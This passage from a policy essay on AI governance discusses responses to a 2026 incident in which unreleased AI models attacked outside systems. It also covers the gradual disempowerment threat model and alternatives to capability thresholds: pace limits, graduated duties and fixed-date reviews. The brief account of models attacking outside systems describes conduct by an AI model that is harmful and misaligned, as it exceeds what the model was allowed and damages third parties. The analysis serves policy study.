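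Yudkowsky was right that even a dramatic event would leave people disagreeing, but embarrassment explains little of what happened. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were openly calling for a slower pace, and Trump was openly refusing. They had different interests and different views of the danger, and an event that everyone notices doesn't remove those differences. Grace's account fits the developers better, since they acted without waiting for consensus, though most of their actions lasted weeks rather than months. One summer is a small sample, and an attack that killed people might bring governments together.

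Gradual release prepares people only for models they can use, and the models behind the attack were unreleased. Platformer adds that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Cotra warned in 2025 that people outside the AI companies might feel a sudden change if the companies used their strongest systems mainly for their own research.

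A developer doesn't need universal agreement on a point of departure if it decides beforehand how it will respond. It could commit to stopping a training run whenever a model attacks an outside system, and to restarting only after independent investigators have reported. An attack is much easier to recognise than a level of capability, but the rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

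### Losing influence without a decisive event

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that might develop without a clear warning. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these organisations need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, the organisations have less reason to look after human interests. This could happen without any AI system breaking a rule or seeking power.

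Strikes show how people can lose influence as AI does more of the work. When people do all the work in an industry, a strike stops production. When AI does half, a strike halves output, and when AI does 95%, the employer may hardly notice. The workers keep the legal right to strike throughout, and there is no particular year in which they lose their power. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would likewise depend less on its citizens' work, as some oil-rich states do now.

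Losses in one area can make it harder for people to protect themselves in another. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and if AI also produces most of what people read and watch, voters may find it harder to organise against those laws. Competition keeps the process going. Cotra suggested that human chief executives might end up in charge only in name, because a company that overruled its AI would lose to rivals that didn't. Narayanan agreed that companies are heading towards heavy reliance on AI but compared it to their reliance on the internet, and wasn't sure it was a safety risk.

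The main objection is that people would still own the companies and be able to vote. If AI systems do what their users want, users can ask for warnings about threats to their interests and for help resisting them. Past technologies also took over most farm work, but the farm workers' descendants did not become powerless, because other employers needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a warning doesn't help someone who can't act on it alone. An executive may know that companies are giving up too much control and still be unable to stop without losing customers. Governments could set limits for everyone, if they act while they still depend on the public. The comparison with farming holds only while people are better than AI at some work that others need. Current models are still poor at judgement and unreliable on long tasks, so people have that leverage now, but nobody knows how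 long it will last.

If the danger is real, thresholds for individual models won't detect it, because people lose influence through the way organisations use models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to watch adoption rather than capability, though they find the slow pace of adoption reassuring. Governments could track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often managers overrule an AI recommendation. These figures have no obvious danger point either, so someone would have to review them regularly.

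### Three alternatives to a point

Rules can limit how fast AI advances, increase a developer's duties as its models improve, or require decisions on fixed dates. These approaches avoid setting a single capability threshold, but they still require choosing the maximum pace, how duties increase with capability, or the dates.

| Approach | What someone has to measure | What remains arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
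| Limit on the pace | Progress over time, at every leading company | The permitted rate |
| Graduated duties | The capability or risk of each model | How steeply the duties rise |
| Scheduled decisions | Nothing to start the review, but capability and risk to decide it | The dates, and what happens if nobody decides |

### Limiting the pace

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and a letter called Pacing the Frontier both favour limits on the rate of progress. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but a company can't coordinate the industry's pace by itself.

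Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increase the computation used for new models.

Slower progress gives testers and legislatures more time. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, models gain 35 points in two and a half years; at half that pace, the same gain takes five years. Testers could finish laboratory trials before the next model made the results out of date, and legislatures could respond to models while they were still in use. But the models still reach the same level. Similarly, a self-torturer who turns his dial once a fortnight instead of once a week still reaches setting 1,000, unless he uses the extra time to decide where to stop.

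Computation is the easiest source of progress to limit, but it is not the only one. Anthropic's estimates imply that effective compute grows 11.8-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 2.8. If an agreement let computation only double each year, effective compute would still grow 5.6-fold, and the progress that now takes 12 months would take about 17. If AI then doubled the pace of algorithmic research, so that algorithms improved 7.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow nearly 16-fold a year under the same limit, which is faster than it grows now without one.

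Keep the Future Human, a proposal for international controls, deals with a similar problem by letting an agency adjust a ceiling on computation. The agency could lower the ceiling to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can give strong guarantees of safety. It would then have to estimate algorithmic progress, much of which companies keep secret.

A limit on capability itself would cover every source of progress, but regulators would have trouble measuring capability, as METR did at Anthropic, where the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. They would also have to decide when to impose the limit. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems that can improve themselves. Such a slowdown would depend on someone recognising how close those systems are,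 so it would again require looking for a point of departure.

### Duties that rise with capability

Anthropic plans to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases. The lowest rung might require a public description of the model, and higher rungs might add outside testing, tighter security and eventually permission before training.

The main advantage of requirements that increase gradually with capability is that small measurement errors have small consequences. Suppose a model scores 159 on an index, and the true figure could be up to three points higher or lower. If safeguards costing 100 units become compulsory at 160, that error could decide whether the developer has to pay the full 100 units, which gives it a strong reason to dispute the score. If the cost instead rises by five units for each point above 150, the developer pays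 45 units, and the correct amount would be between 30 and 60. The developer also gains little by keeping a score just below a particular number.

A ladder of requirements works for duties that come in degrees, such as hours of testing or the number of staff with access to a model's files. A ladder with four rungs still has boundaries between them, though less depends on each. At the top, some decisions can't be graduated, because a developer either starts a training run or doesn't. Someone also has to decide whether any rung forbids further development. If none does, a rich developer can continue as long as it pays for the safeguards, even if they are no longer good enough.

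### Decisions on fixed dates

A review held on a fixed date doesn't depend on a capability test. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and a developer can't postpone it by testing badly. Microsoft and OpenAI gained these advantages when they replaced AGI with fixed dates, 2030 and 2032. Scheduled reviews also suit gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an incident that prompts a special meeting.

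The reviewers still have to make a decision when they meet, and the evidence may be as inconclusive as before. If it is, the default matters most. Inconclusive evidence favours the developer if training continues unless the reviewers stop it, whereas the developer has to persuade them to renew its permission if that permission would otherwise expire.

Britain has long required Parliament to reauthorize the army regularly, so nobody has to identify the moment at which an army becomes a threat to liberty. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made a standing army in peacetime illegal without Parliament's consent, and the law that keeps the armed forces in being still lapses unless Parliament renews it, by a vote each year and a new act every five years. The vote has become a formality, however, and regular AI reviews could become one too if reviewers only ask what has changed since the last review. Reviewers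 can guard against this by comparing each year's models with a fixed reference and writing down, before the results arrive, what would make them refuse approval.

Fixed review dates also rely on a fairly steady pace of progress. If that pace doubles, an annual review has to cover twice as much change as its designers expected. As with full assessments of models, the review can happen early if total change passes a limit or an incident meets a written description. The limit would again be somewhat arbitrary, but crossing it would only bring the meeting forward, so an error of a few points would take up some of the reviewers' time and wouldn't by itself stop a release.
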